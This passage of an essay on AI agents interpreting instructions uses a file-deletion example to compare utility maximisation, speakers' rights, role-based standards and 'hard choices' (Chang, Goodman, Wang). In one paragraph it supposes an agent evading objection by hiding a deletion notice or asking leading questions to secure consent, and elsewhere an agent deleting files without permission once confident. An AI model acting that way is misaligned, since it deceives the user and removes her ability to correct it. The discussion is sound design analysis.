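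In the first test, the agent may archive the reports, since she can reopen the matter tomorrow, but it may not delete them. In the second, even if the agent is 99.5% sure, it may not do something that prevents her from reopening the matter. It must either ask or put the files in a recycle bin for thirty days, which carries out the likely reading and keeps the unlikely one available. The recycle bin also protects a speaker who meant something the agent never thought of, such as deleting only the superseded drafts, because she can still reopen the matter.

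Where there is no recycle bin, following the rule reduces utility. Asking in the second test is worth 0.45 less than deleting, so over a thousand such instructions, asking loses 450 units of utility and saves five people's files. Some people will think that saving those files does not justify a thousand interruptions. Delay can also cause harm, for instance if the reports contain personal data that the company must legally erase today.

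A critic can restate all this as maximisation by giving an infinite penalty to any act that breaks the rule, and this is true in the loose sense in which almost any behaviour maximises something. But a maximiser with finite utilities will delete the reports once it is sure enough, while an agent that respects the speaker's right still needs her permission, however sure it is. If the designer builds the rule only as a penalty in training, the agent may learn to prevent objections, perhaps by mentioning the deletion where she is unlikely to read it. A check that blocks the act until she has agreed prevents the simplest version of this, though the agent can still use leading questions to get her agreement.

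The language of commitments also raises the question of who owes them. If an agent says "I'll keep a copy" and doesn't, the speaker has a complaint, but the agent may not be able to take responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that people can't help describing chatbots' output in terms of commitments and promises, which leaves a gap when nobody takes responsibility for them. A company could fill this gap by accepting its agent's promises as its own.

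### Standards that belong to a role

A right to reopen protects the speaker, but the auditors also have a stake in the reports, and they aren't part of the conversation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al.) argues that an AI system should follow the standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, instead of trying to match one person's preferences. It proposes that everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those standards, so the auditors could take part. The paper also denies that a rational agent has to maximise expected utility, and suggests building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't add up to a single utility function.

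Suppose the company, its staff and its auditors have agreed that an assistant handling records never destroys them before an audit without written confirmation. The agent then asks in both tests and does not need to work out whether 0.5% is worth a question. The standard applies even when the speaker and the agent have perfectly grounded the instruction as meaning deletion.

This answers the question of who sets the threshold better than the earlier proposals do. A company that raised $c$ to make its assistant less annoying would be changing an agreement that other people could see. But these agreements are slow to make, and a general-purpose assistant will often face requests that no standard covers. Stakeholders may also disagree, since the staff who have to answer the questions may want fewer of them than the auditors do.

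Some of the negotiators may themselves be maximising, choosing the standard because they expect it to give the best results overall. But people who value different things can accept the same rule for different reasons, which is partly why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer agreement to adding up preferences. The auditors may care about evidence and the speaker about her job, and they can agree on written confirmation without weighing the two on a common scale. The agent could still maximise within the rule by choosing the most useful move it permits.

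### Handing back hard choices

A speaker torn between a tidy folder and a complete record still has no single scale on which to weigh them. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning they are incommensurable but can be compared. In *Human in the Loop!*, she proposes that machines should recognise these hard choices and bring in a person to settle them.

Like Wang, Chang separates hard choices from uncertainty. Not knowing which option is better is like choosing between two closed boxes, and nothing about the options rules out flipping a coin. In a hard choice, Chang holds, the relation between the options never makes a coin flip permissible, though outside reasons, such as saving time, may. An agent could therefore pick at random between two equally suitable archive folders without asking the speaker, but it shouldn't pick at random between keeping her folder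 tidy and keeping her record complete.

The reason lies in how people resolve such choices. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, explains Chang's view that when the existing reasons don't settle a choice, a person can create a new reason by committing to an option. The agent's question then has a different purpose from the questions in REVOIR. The speaker forms a preference by answering "Keep the record complete", rather than reporting one she already had, which is what the middle thesis says about unfinished intentions. Goodman concludes that AI can't and shouldn't resolve some choices.

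In the first test, a good handover would explain that deleting the reports gives her an empty folder, that archiving them keeps the record, and that she has to decide which she cares about more. The agent can leave the files alone until she decides. In the second test, the proposal has no effect, because the speaker who wants the archive has a definite wish that the agent thinks unlikely. The agent is only uncertain about what the speaker wants, so a check for hard choices would not be triggered.

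Wang criticises Chang and Goodman for not saying which kinds of AI they mean or how a machine would recognise a hard choice, and suggests using an ensemble of systems instead of one. In a simple version, each system might weight the criteria differently. Suppose deletion scores 10 for tidiness and 0 for completeness, while archiving scores 4 and 9. A system with weights of 0.4 for tidiness and 0.6 for completeness ranks archiving higher, by 7 to 4. One with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 ranks deletion higher, by 8 to 5. If adding an index to the archive raises its completeness score to 9.5, the two rankings still differ. A single system with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would have scored both options at 6 before the index was added, and ranked archiving higher afterwards. Rankings that still differ after a small improvement to one option are thus a rough sign of parity. But a designer has to choose the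 range of weights, and a wide enough range makes almost every choice look hard.

Handing choices back can also become tiresome, since, as Goodman notes, hard choices needn't be important and may be far more common than people think. Nor is it always possible. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, which selects a new path at every moment and can't stop to consult its passenger about comfort and speed. Wang also doubts that machines could take over the commitment themselves. To resolve a hard choice instead of just picking, they would have to change their own objectives, and the risks of letting them do that are difficult to assess.

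A maximiser might also return hard choices to the speaker. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) studies when an agent should act on its present utilities and when it should pause to refine them, so a maximiser can treat pausing to reflect as another action with an expected value. The two approaches differ when the agent can predict the answer. If it is 99.9% sure that the speaker, once asked, will decide she cares more about a tidy folder, a maximiser has almost nothing to gain from asking, so it deletes the reports. On Chang's view, she hasn't made the decision yet, even if the agent has predicted it correctly.
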